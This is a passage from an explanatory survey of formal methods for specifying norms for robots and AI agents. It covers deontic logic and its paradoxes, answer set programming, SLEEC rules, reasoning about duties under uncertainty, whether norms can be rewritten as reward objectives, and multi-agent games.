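K holds because if "*A* implies *B*" and *A* are both true in every ideal world, *B* is too. D requires every world to have at least one ideal world, so nobody can be obliged both to do something and not to do it. The logic deliberately omits a third principle, that whatever is obligatory is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* notes that the matching principle holds for necessity, but if it held for obligation, nobody could ever violate a norm.

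Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, translated this logic into the input language of an existing theorem prover and compared four ethical codes for two hospital robots. One robot could end a patient's life support, and the other could delay the delivery of pain medication. Only the code that forbade both actions guaranteed the best outcome. This guarantee holds only if the robots obey, because O refers only to ideal worlds.

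The logic also has odd consequences because O*A* implies O*B* whenever *A* logically implies *B*. If Hal ought to pay Carla, then he ought to pay her or burn down her house, because paying makes "pay or burn" true. This is a version of Ross's paradox, originally about mailing or burning a letter. Similarly, Hal can compensate Carla for a theft only if there was a theft, so if he ought to compensate her for it, the logic implies that there ought to have been a theft.

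### Chisholm's puzzle

A *contrary-to-duty obligation* takes effect when someone has violated another obligation. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic cannot handle even a simple one. In the insulin case, let *t* mean that Hal takes the insulin and *p* that he leaves payment.

1. O¬*t*: Hal ought not to take the insulin.
2. O(¬*t* → ¬*p*): it ought to be that if he does not take it, he leaves no payment.
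3. *t* → O*p*: if he takes it, he ought to leave payment.
4. *t*: he takes it.

The second statement is slightly artificial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives a more natural version, in which you ought to apologise if you break a promise but not if you keep it.

All four statements can be true together, yet the logic derives a contradiction from them. By K, statement 2 gives O¬*t* → O¬*p*, and with statement 1 this gives O¬*p*. Statements 3 and 4 give O*p*. By D, O*p* implies ¬O¬*p*, which contradicts the first result. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a program that reasoned this way could conclude that Hal ought to burn down the house.

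The obvious suspect is the way statements 2 and 3 express "if", since one has the conditional inside the O and the other has it outside. Furbach and colleagues examined three versions of a similar example, about theft and punishment. Here they are for Hal:

| Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬*t* → ¬*p*) | *t* → O*p* | Contradiction |
| O(¬*t* → ¬*p*) | O(*t* → *p*) | Statement 3 follows from statement 1 |
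| ¬*t* → O¬*p* | *t* → O*p* | Statement 2 follows from statement 4 |

In the middle version, statement 3 adds nothing. Hal takes no insulin in any ideal world, so "if he takes it, he pays" is trivially true there, as is "if he takes it, he burns down the house". Furbach and colleagues prefer the last version, which is consistent and implies that Hal ought to pay. But in that version statement 2 is true merely because Hal took the insulin, and "if he does not take it, he ought to leave payment" is true for the same reason.

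The underlying problem is that the logic separates worlds only into ideal and non-ideal. After the theft, Hal can no longer reach an ideal world, so he needs to know which of the remaining worlds is best.

### What each repair adds

Dyadic deontic logic adds a ranking of all the worlds. O(*A*|*B*), "*A* is obligatory given *B*", is true if *A* holds in the best worlds where *B* holds. Suppose the ranking for Hal, from best to worst, is:

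1. no theft and no payment
2. no theft, but a payment
3. theft and payment
4. theft and no payment

Then he ought not to steal, he ought not to pay given that he does not steal, and he ought to pay given that he steals. These norms are consistent, and none of them makes another redundant. However, the writer has to supply a ranking, and the norms alone do not determine whether the second world is better than the third.

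Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, point out that logics of this kind struggle with *factual detachment*, the step from "Hal ought to pay if he steals" and "Hal has stolen" to "Hal ought to pay". Hal leaves no payment in the best world overall, so the logic also contains an unconditional duty not to pay, and detaching the duty to pay would make the two conflict again. But a robot that has just taken the insulin still has to determine what to do now.

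Defeasible rules hold unless an exception applies. They are useful for rules such as "do not take other people's medicine, except to save a life", but a violation is not an exception. Hatschka and colleagues illustrate this with rules about a holiday cottage. There must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, a fence is allowed. The seaside rule is an exception, so an owner by the sea who builds a fence has done nothing wrong and may paint it any colour. An inland owner who builds a white fence has followed the rule about colour but still violated the rule against fences. Rewriting the rules as "no fence, unless it is white" would wrongly treat that white fence as an exception.

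Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, treats a norm as a pair (condition, content) instead of a formula. It takes facts as input and returns duties as output, so factual detachment is built in. Hal's norms are (always, ¬*t*), (¬*t*, ¬*p*) and (*t*, *p*). If the input is *t*, the ban on theft produces ¬*t*, which contradicts the input. A constrained version therefore keeps the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the input. Here it sets aside the ban and keeps the other two norms, so the output is *p*. According to Engesser and Ciabattoni, these logics cannot express higher-order norms, which are norms about other norms.

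Two other repairs use *answer set programming*, in which a solver looks for answer sets, sets of facts that a program's rules support. The language has two kinds of negation: `-take` means that Hal definitely does not take the insulin, and `not take` means only that the program cannot establish that he does. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, represent norms as global constraints, which reject unacceptable answer sets but never add facts. In their style, Hal's case looks like this:

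```
take :- not -take, not take.
:- -take, not -pay.
:- take, not pay.
take.
```

The first line is the ban. It rules out any answer set with neither `take` nor `-take`, because the line would then make `take` true on the condition that it is not true. The second line rejects any answer set in which Hal refrains from theft without also refraining from payment, and the third rejects any in which he steals and does not pay. The last line establishes `take` independently, so the ban has no effect. If the solver is free to choose whether Hal pays, the only remaining answer set is the one in which he pays.

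This representation is compact and can be run as a program, but the ban disappears once Hal has broken it. Gupta and colleagues think a person would also drop the obligation, but someone who steals and then stops trying to comply has still violated the ban. They also use the same form for exceptions. In another example, you must not eat with your fingers, but you must if the host serves asparagus. The program switches off the rule about fingers the same way it switches off the ban on theft, so the form of the rules doesn't distinguish an exception from a violation. A writer can partly fix this by giving the condition that switches off the rule a name that indicates a violation, such as "failed to return the car".

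Hatschka and colleagues use weak constraints instead. A *weak constraint* has a weight and a level, and the solver may break it for a penalty. The solver minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level first, then at each lower level in turn. One constraint penalises answer sets that lack the ban on theft, and another penalises those in which Hal steals but has no duty to pay. A fixed set of rules also discards any answer set in which an agent has a duty and breaks it. So if Hal steals and pays, the answer set contains his duty to pay but not the ban, and the breach appears only as one penalty. If he steals and does not pay, the answer set can contain neither the ban nor the duty to pay, so it incurs both penalties.

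Engesser and Ciabattoni note that this pattern works with any positive weights, because violating both norms always carries more total weight than violating only the first. But the writer has to choose the weights carefully once several other norms interact with these two.

### Do norms have a logic at all?

An old objection to formalizing norms is that logic studies how the truth of some statements guarantees the truth of others, but a command such as "Pay Carla!" is neither true nor false. In the 1930s Jørgen Jørgensen saw that this leads to a dilemma, because people plainly do reason with norms. If the rule is to pay anyone whose insulin you take, and you took Carla's, then you should pay Carla. This conclusion seems as inescapable as any in ordinary logic.

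The usual answer is to distinguish a norm from a statement about what a body of norms requires. "According to the hospital's code, Hal ought to pay Carla" is true or false, and a program can derive it from the hospital's code and the facts. Input/output logic goes further and gives the norms themselves no truth values, because it uses them only to turn inputs into outputs. Gupta and colleagues respond to the dilemma by treating norms as constraints, which accept or reject worlds without being true or false.

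This seems to be enough for specifications. The people who approve a robot want to know what its rules require in a given case, and a program can work that out whether or not the rules are morally correct. But every conclusion is relative to a particular code, so if the hospital and the law have different rules, the specification has to record which code produced each duty.

### Permissions, conflicts and powers

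In standard deontic logic, a permission is only the absence of a prohibition. If no norm forbids Hal to borrow Carla's ladder, he may borrow it. An *explicit permission* is a norm in its own right. If Carla has told Hal that he may take her insulin in an emergency, he has an exception to the ban on theft. A new rule against entering other people's houses would automatically end any permission that rested only on the absence of such a rule, but it might not cancel Carla's. The distinction also matters for actions that no norm covers. If a robot treats these as permitted, it may do anything its designers forgot to forbid, but it can do very little if it treats them as prohibited, so the specification has to include a default.

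Few of the repairs treat permission well. Gupta and colleagues turn a permission into a constraint that rejects any answer set in which the act is definitely false. If Carla permits Hal to take the insulin and the program records that he left it alone, no answer set remains, just as if he had broken a hard constraint. Standard deontic logic has a different problem, with permissions that offer a choice. If Carla says that Hal may take a vial or an insulin pen, she normally means that he may take whichever he likes, but in the logic "Hal may take a vial or a pen" is true even if he is permitted to take only the pen.

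Duties can also conflict without anyone having done wrong. Hatschka and colleagues take an example from the literature in which a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner when their child needs urgent help. Standard deontic logic turns these duties into a contradiction and makes everything obligatory. With weak constraints, the writer puts the child at level 3 and the dinner at level 2, and the only answer set contains the duty to help the child. If several minor duties together should equal a major one, the writer can put them all at the same level and weight them accordingly, for example by giving three minor duties a weight of 1 each and the major duty a weight of 3.

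The logic of Engesser and Ciabattoni allows the same act to be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. This is probably closer to how the parent sees it, since a duty that still exists explains why they owe the friend an apology. The logic avoids problems by being very restrictive. An obligation can apply only to a single basic statement or to another norm, never to statements joined by "and" or "or", so Ross's paradox cannot arise either.

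A *constitutive rule* defines what counts as what, and does not itself require or forbid anything. For example, a signature on this form counts as consent, and a bank transfer counts as payment. Someone who leaves the form unsigned has not consented, but has not violated the rule either. Constitutive rules also create powers. When Carla says "help yourself", her words change what Hal may do, because some background rule gives owners the power to permit.

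A planning language can handle the simpler cases by deriving "Hal has paid" from "Hal has sent a transfer". Powers are harder because an action then has to change which norms are in force, so the norms have to be part of the state. Engesser and Ciabattoni leave constitutive norms to future work, but their logic has some of what is needed. One norm can contain another, as in "where drinking is forbidden, smoking ought to be forbidden too", and an agent's decisions can include norms.

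### Rules with exceptions and time limits

Lawyers and nurses are unlikely to write any of these formulas. *SLEEC* rules, named for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns, are meant for them. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, developed the language's syntax with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. Section 1 asked for a way to write "obliged to pay, if able", and SLEEC has one:

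```
Repay when InsulinTaken then PayOwner within 7 days
      unless takerPenniless
```

A rule has a trigger, an optional further condition and a response. "Unless" introduces a *defeater*, a circumstance that cancels or replaces the response. "Within" sets a deadline, and "otherwise" can add a fallback if the robot misses it. A prohibition must have a time limit so that it doesn't disable an action permanently. The rules bind only the robot, and the language has no construct for explicit permission.

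Getir Yaman and colleagues give rules for a drone that films a warehouse fire and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives. They include these:

| Rule | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The camera starts and a person is nearby | Sound the alarm |
| 2 | The camera starts and a person is nearby | Sound the alarm within 2 seconds |
| 3 | The alarm sounds | Do not fly home for 5 minutes |
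| 4 | The camera starts | Sound the alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case fly home, unless the temperature is above 35°C |
| A | The battery is critical and the temperature is below 25°C | Fly home within 1 minute |

The alarm in rules 1 and 2 warns people that the drone is filming them. Rule 4 instead reflects the view that a loud alarm close to a person is antisocial. Its last clause requires nothing because the heat it specifies suggests a fire, and the need to film the fire outweighs privacy.

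To check the rules, a tool translates each one into a process in a formal language for concurrent systems, with an event called "tock" for each second that passes. A model checker, a program that searches all possible sequences of events, then runs pairs of rules together. Two rules conflict if they can reach a point where nothing can happen except, at most, the passing of time. Rule 1 is redundant because rule 2 is stricter. Rules 3 and A conflict, and the tool returns an example in which the battery becomes critical at 20°C and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, rule A requires the drone to fly home immediately, but rule 3 still forbids it.

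The same method can check whether a model of the robot's software satisfies a rule. A simple drone design satisfied rule 2 but broke rule 3, because the drone could fly home one second after sounding the alarm.

Getir Yaman and colleagues expect most agents to need tens of rules, not hundreds, so checking every pair should remain feasible. But even if every pair is compatible, the whole set may be inconsistent, because three rules can in principle block one another in a circle.

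Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, instead translate such rules into ordinary propositional logic. Their example is a care robot that must open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it must refuse and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it must open them. With *a* for the request, *d* for dressed, *h* for highly distressed, *o* for the duty to open, *n* for the duty not to open and *s* for the duty to explain, the rule becomes:

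(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*)

Many existing programs can reason with this translation, although deciding whether a set of rules implies a given duty is coNP-complete, so the worst cases are probably intractable. The translation does not represent deadlines. It also treats *o* and *n* as unrelated letters, so a set of rules that requires the robot both to open the curtains and to keep them closed counts as consistent unless somebody adds a rule that *o* and *n* exclude each other.

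More worryingly, the two groups read nested exceptions differently. Suppose the drone starts its camera at 36°C with nobody nearby. Getir Yaman and colleagues take the last "unless" in rule 4 to override everything before it, so the drone need not do anything. Troquard and colleagues translate each "unless" as modifying only the clause just before it. The clause about a nearby person does not apply, so neither does its exception for heat, and the drone must sound the alarm. They mention that the other reading is possible, but their curtain rule doesn't reveal the difference, because a dressed but distressed user gets the curtains opened either way. A committee could approve rule 4 in plain English without noticing that it has two meanings.

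### Duties under ignorance

Most of these rules depend on facts the agent may not know, such as whether a person is nearby. The standard test case is the miners puzzle, which Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane discussed in 2010. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and a rescuer doesn't know which. Water is rising, and the rescuer has only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, and blocking the wrong one saves none. If the rescuer blocks neither, both shafts fill halfway and nine miners survive.

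Almost everyone thinks the rescuer ought to block neither shaft. But it is easy to agree that the rescuer ought to block A if the miners are in A, and B if they are in B. Since they are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuer ought to block one of the shafts.

A decision process easily gives the right answer, but it is difficult to find a logic of "ought" that agrees with it. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) does this by building expected value into the "ought" operator. The logic assigns each possible world a value, simulates each available action, and averages the values of the worlds the agent considers possible after that action. An agent ought to do α under condition φ if φ holds after α and no alternative has a higher average.

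| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if they are in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

So the rescuer ought to block neither shaft. The first step of the faulty argument also fails under this definition, because the condition φ does not change which worlds go into the average. "The rescuer ought to block A, given that the miners are in A" is therefore false as long as the rescuer doesn't know where they are. This is a drawback, since the sentence sounds true, especially from someone who can see the miners.

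The logic can also represent how one person's knowledge can affect another's duties. In Cignarale's second example, Alice must choose a drug for a patient. One drug works almost always, but not at all if the patient has an allergy. The other works 40% of the time, with or without the allergy. Alice doesn't know about the allergy, so the first drug has an average value of 50 for her and she ought to give it. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic and that the first drug is therefore worth 0. If Bethany told her, Alice would instead have a duty to give the second drug, and it follows in the logic that Bethany ought to tell her.

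However, the logic gives every possible world equal weight. If the rescuer were 95% sure that the miners were in A, blocking A would save 9.5 of them on average, which is better than 9, but the logic cannot yet express this. It also has no operators for permission or prohibition. Its agents always know what they ought to do, so it cannot describe someone who does not know their own duty.

Engesser and Ciabattoni make belief (the "doxastic" in their paper's title) part of the norm's condition. Suppose a self-driving car should move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, but there may be a cyclist on that side. Their logic distinguishes "do not move right if you believe there is a cyclist" from "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". If the car is unsure whether a cyclist is there, only the second norm applies.

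Each norm has a weight, and the agent minimises the total weight of its violations in the worst case that its beliefs allow. Suppose the norms depend on the facts, and one of weight 1 requires a car to move right when an emergency vehicle approaches, while another of weight 2 forbids moving right when a cyclist is there. The car believes that an ambulance is coming and is unsure about the cyclist. Moving right may violate the norm of weight 2, and staying violates the norm of weight 1, so the car should stay. If there is in fact no cyclist, moving right would have violated neither norm, so the best decision given the car's beliefs differs from the best decision given the facts.

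The two coincide if the norms depend only on the car's own beliefs and those beliefs are true. A program can then also translate the problem in polynomial time into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem for which good solvers exist. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation.

Planning for the worst case also solves the miners puzzle. If blocking the wrong shaft has a weight of 10 and leaving both open has a weight of 1, the rescuer should leave both open. But the recommendation is the same even when the rescuer is 99.9% sure that the miners are in A, as long as B is possible, which seems far too cautious.

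Tying norms to beliefs can also reward ignorance. A ban that applies only if the car believes there is a cyclist never applies to a car with a broken sensor. The cautious wording fixes this case. But a road authority would probably also want to require the car to know whether a cyclist is there, and the logic cannot express this norm because its obligations cannot be about beliefs.

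## Whether norms can be rewritten as objectives

If every norm could be restated as something to maximise, a specification language would need to represent only environments and objectives. Philosophers including James Dreier and Douglas Portmore argue that every plausible moral theory can be restated this way. This is called *consequentializing*, because it turns the theory into a form of consequentialism.

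Dreier's recipe, as Brown (2011) quotes it in *Consequentialize This*, is to take the features of an action that a theory considers relevant and "build them into the consequences". If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, a broken promise comes first in a lexicographic order. The argument behind the recipe has three premises:

1. A moral theory sorts the options in each situation into permitted and forbidden ones.
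2. Some ranking of options puts exactly the permitted ones at the top in every situation.
3. That ranking can serve as the theory's account of what is good.

If all three are true, the original theory and the instruction "do what is best according to this ranking" give the same verdicts in every situation. Brown calls two such theories *deontically equivalent*.

The first premise is fairly safe, although it ignores some distinctions. If Carla gives Hal the vial she needs herself, she does more than morality requires, but a list of permitted options does not show this. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, suggest adding a second function that picks out what a saint would do. A robot that only has to avoid wrongdoing does not need this second function.

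### The last apple

Some ordinary rules conflict with the second premise. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. One of Sen's examples is a polite dinner guest who may take an apple if two are left in the basket but takes nothing if only one is left, because taking the last one would be rude.

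"Nothing" must rank strictly above "an apple" when one apple is left but no higher than "an apple" when two are left, so no fixed ranking works. The obvious solution is to split "an apple" into "the last apple" and "an apple that is not the last", and to rank only "the last apple" below "nothing". This is easy in a Markov decision process, because the state can include the number of apples and the reward can depend on it.

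But Dietrich and List point out that redescription can make the second premise trivial. If the description of each option includes the entire situation, no option occurs in more than one situation, so every set of verdicts fits some ranking. That ranking only lists the verdicts in another notation, so it has the same fault as the translator in Section 1 that solves Hal's case and outputs "take the insulin".

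### Which theories escape

Brown avoids this by fixing what an option is. Each option is a complete possible world, the one that would result if the agent chose it, and the same world can appear on many menus. A theory is then a function *R*, where *R*ᵢ(*A*) is the set of worlds that agent *i* may choose from the menu *A*. The theory is consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of worlds puts the permitted worlds at the top in every situation. Brown proves that this is equivalent to three conditions together:

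- Agent neutrality: *R*ᵢ(*A*) = *R*ⱼ(*A*) for all agents *i* and *j*.
- No moral dilemmas: *R*ᵢ(*A*) is never empty.
- Dominance: if *x* and *y* are on both menus *A* and *B*, and *R*ᵢ(*A*) contains *x* but not *y*, then *R*ᵢ(*B*) does not contain *y*.

The situations have no dates, so the model also takes for granted that what is good does not change with time.

A single ranking guarantees all three conditions. To prove the converse, Brown builds a ranking on which *y* is at least as good as *x* if *y* is permitted when the menu contains only those two. Since there are no dilemmas, at least one of any pair is permitted, so the ranking is complete. To show that it is also transitive, suppose that *y* is at least as good as *x*, and *z* as *y*, but *z* is not at least as good as *x*. On a menu of all three, *z* is forbidden, because it is forbidden in the pair with *x* and, by dominance, remains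 forbidden on the larger menu. World *y* is forbidden too, because if it were permitted while *z* was not, then by dominance *z* would be forbidden in the pair with *y*, where it is in fact permitted. The same reasoning then rules out *x*. No world on the menu is permitted, which contradicts the assumption that there are no dilemmas. Dominance also ensures that the top of this ranking matches the permitted worlds on larger menus.

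Absolutist theories can violate the second condition, for example if Hal must either break a promise or tell a lie and both are always wrong. Sen's guest violates dominance, as does a theory that permits any option with at least 0.8 times the welfare of every alternative. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96 and the option worth 80 is forbidden. If we replace 120 with 60, the threshold falls to 80 and the same option is permitted, although the one worth 100 is still available. This theory is harder to write as a reward than the rule about apples, because the threshold depends on the best available policy, which the solver would have to find before the threshold could be set.

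Theories with *side constraints* violate agent neutrality. On such a theory, Hal must not kill one person even to stop Carla from killing two, and she must not kill one to stop him from killing two. Dreier and Portmore reply that the good can be relative to the agent, so the best outcome relative to Hal need not be the best relative to Carla. Brown objects that nobody ever has to choose between being Hal in one world and being Carla in another, so many different rankings would fit the theory equally well and no single one would be *the* good. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues against Brown that even an agent-neutral consequentialism can include such constraints if it assesses states from a first-person perspective.

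This dispute matters less for specifications than for philosophy, because a designer needs only one reward function that works, whether or not others would too. A robot's reward function can also penalise only killings by the robot itself.

### One killing now or two later

Time is a more serious obstacle. Suppose that unless Hal kills one person on Monday, he will kill two on Tuesday. A constraint against killing forbids him to kill on Monday. A penalty of 1 per killing gives −1 if he kills on Monday and −2 if he refrains, so killing on Monday scores higher. Penalizing Hal only for his own killings doesn't change this, because he would be the killer on either day.

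The penalty could instead be relative to time, so that a killing counts 3 on the day of the choice and 1 on any other day. On Monday, killing scores −3 and refraining −2, so Hal refrains, as the constraint requires. However, the ranking changes as the days pass:

| Day of evaluation | Kill one on Monday | Kill two on Tuesday | Better history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −1 | −2 | Kill one on Monday |
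| Monday | −3 | −2 | Kill two on Tuesday |
| Tuesday | −1 | −6 | Kill one on Monday |

On Sunday, Hal plans a killing for Monday. On Monday he refuses to carry it out, and on Tuesday he regards his refusal as a mistake. He might arrange things on Sunday so that he cannot back out. An ordinary solver works backwards from one objective, so it cannot use a ranking that changes daily. The weight of 3 on present killings is also too small if refraining would lead to four killings. Giving present killings absolute priority solves that problem, but Hal would still plan the killing on Sunday. A rule that checks each action as it comes up and rejects any killing gives the right verdict every day.

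One might reply that Hal should kill nobody on Tuesday either, and a program that controls its own conduct that day would find that plan. For a machine, the case arises only if something outside its policy, such as a software fault, will make it kill. The designer could then penalise only the killings that the policy chooses. But this requires deciding which of the robot's movements count as its own choices, and the reward function cannot determine that.

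### Relevant properties and their weights

Dietrich and List represent a moral theory by a function that specifies which properties matter in each situation and a *weighing relation* that ranks sets of properties. An option is permitted if its set of relevant properties ranks at least as high as that of every other available option. The properties can concern the option alone, the situation alone, or the relation between them. For Sen's guest, the only relevant property is "takes the last apple", and having no relevant property ranks above having that one.

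They apply this to a well-known case from Bernard Williams. A captain is about to kill ten innocent people and offers to spare nine if a passer-by called Jim kills the tenth. Under one theory, only the number of deaths matters, so Jim should accept. Another theory adds the property "the chooser kills" and ranks every set of properties that contains it below every set that does not, so he should refuse. A reader of the two specifications could see exactly where they differ.

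The method also handles some verdicts that seem to go in a circle. Suppose a hospital can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or spare several billion people a very slight one. Dietrich and List stipulate that these options produce total welfare of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 respectively. Many people would choose the second over the first and the third over the second, but the first over the third. No ranking of the three options fits these choices. Dietrich and List add the property "disrespectful", which the third option has only when the first is also available, and rank sets of properties that include it below sets that don't. All three verdicts then follow from an ordinary ranking of sets of properties.

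In practice, somebody has to restrict which properties are allowed, because a property such as "is option *x* in situation *K*" would again make the representation trivial. The weighing relation can also be very long, since 20 yes-or-no properties can form over a million sets. Adding up fixed weights, one per property, requires only 20 numbers, but then a property always counts in the same direction. This excludes views such as Jonathan Dancy's, on which being illegal usually counts against an act but may count in favour of it as a protest.

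### Penalties, limits and graded compliance

Engineers have several ways of adding norms to an objective, and these differ in what they allow. The simplest subtracts a penalty for each violation. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, use a graded version. Each norm *i* has a function φᵢ that is zero or positive when the agent complies and negative when it does not, with a size that shows how serious the violation is. The total violation at each step is

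Ψ = Σ αᵢ × max(0, −φᵢ),

where αᵢ is the importance of the norm. The agent then maximises the expected sum of *R* − βΨ, discounted over time, where β sets how much violations count against the task. Taking the maximum with zero prevents good conduct under one norm from cancelling a violation of another. If a robot exceeds its safety requirement by 3 and breaks its privacy requirement by 1, a plain sum with equal weights is +2, but Ψ is still 1.

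Batzorig and colleagues also propose a filter that corrects each action before the robot carries it out. The filter chooses the action *u* that minimises (*u* − *u*₀)² + ηΨ, where *u*₀ is the action the robot first selected. Suppose a robot wants to move at 2 metres per second where the limit is 1, and that φ = 1 − *u*. With η = 1, the filter slows the robot to 1.5, which still breaks the limit. The robot complies only if η is at least 2. They value gradual correction because norms such as fairness and privacy are hard to state as sharp conditions. That is reasonable for fairness, but a speed limit near patients is probably meant never to be exceeded.

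A *constrained Markov decision process* limits expected cost instead of penalizing it, and a limit of zero is an absolute ban. Under the earlier rule that keeps Carla's risk of dying at or below 0.10, Hal should wait an hour and then take the insulin. No extra penalty for her death would make this policy the best one, because it is not best under any weighting of the two people's deaths. So even with three policies and known probabilities, a limit on a harm can lead to a different choice than any penalty for that harm would.

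### Duties derived from the best policy

Conversely, *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) derives obligations from objectives. In its logic, Expected Act Utilitarianism, a version of stit logic for decision processes, an agent ought to see to it that *A* if every optimal policy guarantees *A*. *A* can be a statement about probabilities, such as "the chance of ever reaching the playground is at most 0.25".

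Under this definition, the side effects of an optimal policy become duties. With a reward of −10 for each death, Hal's only optimal policy is to take the insulin at once. Carla then has a 0.25 chance of dying, so the definition implies that Hal ought to see to it that she dies with probability at least 0.25.

To check whether an agent has a given obligation, the program computes an optimal policy, deletes every action the policy does not use, and passes what remains to an existing model checker. On a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, each reported check took between 20 and 25 seconds.

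Their main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7. The drone gets a reward of 10 at the hospital and −1 everywhere else. The policy with the highest reward nearly always crosses a children's playground, so by the definition above the drone has no duty to avoid it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore have the design team specify the duty, and they change the policy without changing the reward. Their best method increases the probability of avoiding the playground whenever it is below 0.75, and otherwise increases the expected reward. With this method the expected reward fell from 142 to almost 120, while with two simpler methods it fell to about 110. But the drone would still cross the playground on about one trip in four. They chose 0.75 for the experiment and say that a real threshold should come from a risk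 analysis.

A second experiment, on 24 random grids, added a *shield*, which blocks any action that would violate the duty. When the program updated its policy only to increase reward, the shield kept its conduct acceptable, but the policy got worse. Without the shield, the policy would have satisfied the duty with a probability below 0.2 on average.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, suggest that the drone's duty might come from a second, implicit reward, separate from the reward for the mission. The agent should then maximise the mission reward among the policies that maximise the implicit one. This assumes that every policy that satisfies the duty maximises the implicit reward, but the definition guarantees only that optimal policies satisfy the duty.

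Nobody writes down the implicit reward, and Makarova and Abbas suspect that for some duties no Markov reward exists. For those duties, someone would have to assign a utility to each whole history, and Makarova and Abbas note that choosing those utilities would require a logical formula. If the formula has to come first, there seems to be little reason to derive the duty from a utility.

Their algorithm therefore works with the formula. It starts from a policy that satisfies the constraint and considers the states one at a time. In each, it keeps only the actions that leave the probability of satisfying the formula high enough, and switches to the best of these if that increases the mission reward. They prove that it stops at a policy that no single permitted change of action can improve, though a better policy may exist. In a model with four states, the algorithm found the best policy, worth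 71.05. In one with six states, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best permitted policy was worth 78.71. Adding random changes of action helped it escape such policies, but under a harder constraint, which required the robot to avoid a hazard on the way to its goal, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

### Are verdicts enough?

Dreier thinks that if two theories give the same verdicts, it matters little which we accept. This is more plausible for machines than for people. If a robot would leave Carla's insulin alone in every situation, she is equally safe whether it does so because theft is forbidden or because theft scores badly. But this condition is hard to meet. The penalty of 5 for theft matches an absolute ban over Hal's three policies, but stops matching it when the theft becomes safer.

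An objective can still guide an agent after a violation, because a policy determines what to do in every state, including those the agent should never have reached. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested a contrary-to-duty obligation by giving the drone a high reward at a checkpoint, forcing it off course towards the playground, and confirming that it then had a duty to head back to its starting point. However, the drone goes back only because that gives it another chance at the reward. Similarly, Hal repays Carla after a theft only if the state records his debt and the reward penalises leaving it unpaid.

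Replacing a prohibition with a penalty also changes what counts as wrongdoing. If the benefit of theft exceeds the fine, stealing is the best action under Hal's objective, and he has nothing to apologise for when he steals. Under a prohibition, he has done wrong even if he had a good reason. A designer can record the violation as a fact, but the objective alone doesn't distinguish a fine from the price of insulin.

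The reasons for a verdict matter most when someone wants to change the specification. Makarova and Abbas describe a home-care robot that should give medication after breakfast, except on fasting days. If the routine is written as a list of rules, a family that no longer wants the exception can delete it. If a single reward function encodes the whole routine, someone has to work out which numbers produce the exception, change them, and check that the rest of the routine still works, such as helping with the shower before making breakfast.

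## Several agents: games, knowledge and shared duties

The small insulin model represents Carla only by her probability of dying. If she can choose too, the results of Hal's actions depend on hers, and the specification has to state what each of them can do, see and want. It also has to state what counts as a solution, because Hal's best policy now depends on Carla's.

A *stochastic game*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, extends the Markov decision process to several agents:

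⟨*N*, *S*, {*A*ᵢ}, *P*, {*R*ᵢ}⟩

The agents in *N* share the states *S* and the transition probabilities *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), but *a* is now a *joint action*, with one action for each agent. Each agent *i* has its own actions *A*ᵢ and reward *R*ᵢ. The partially observable version adds a set of observations for each agent and the probability of each combination of observations. If all the agents have the same reward, this version is a decentralised POMDP.

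Suppose Carla has a nearly empty vial and Hal has the only syringe. A clinic across town will give them a month's insulin if both come in person before it closes. If both stay at home, they can share what is left in the vial. If only one goes, the clinic turns that person away and neither gets an injection in time. Each has to decide without hearing from the other. They care equally about both lives, so one set of values covers them both:

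| | Carla goes | Carla stays |
|---|---|---|
| Hal goes | 10 | 0 |
| Hal stays | 0 | 6 |

Hal should go if Carla goes and stay if she stays, so no single policy is optimal for him regardless of what she does. The usual substitute for an optimal policy is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only their own. Both going and both staying are equilibria, and if Hal aims at the first and Carla at the second, they get 0. Another rule is to choose the policy with the highest guaranteed average payoff. Hal should then go with probability 3/8, which yields 3.75 on average whatever Carla does, but that is less than they would get if both stayed. The tuple does not include either rule, so a specification has to declare one separately.

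### The Game Description Language

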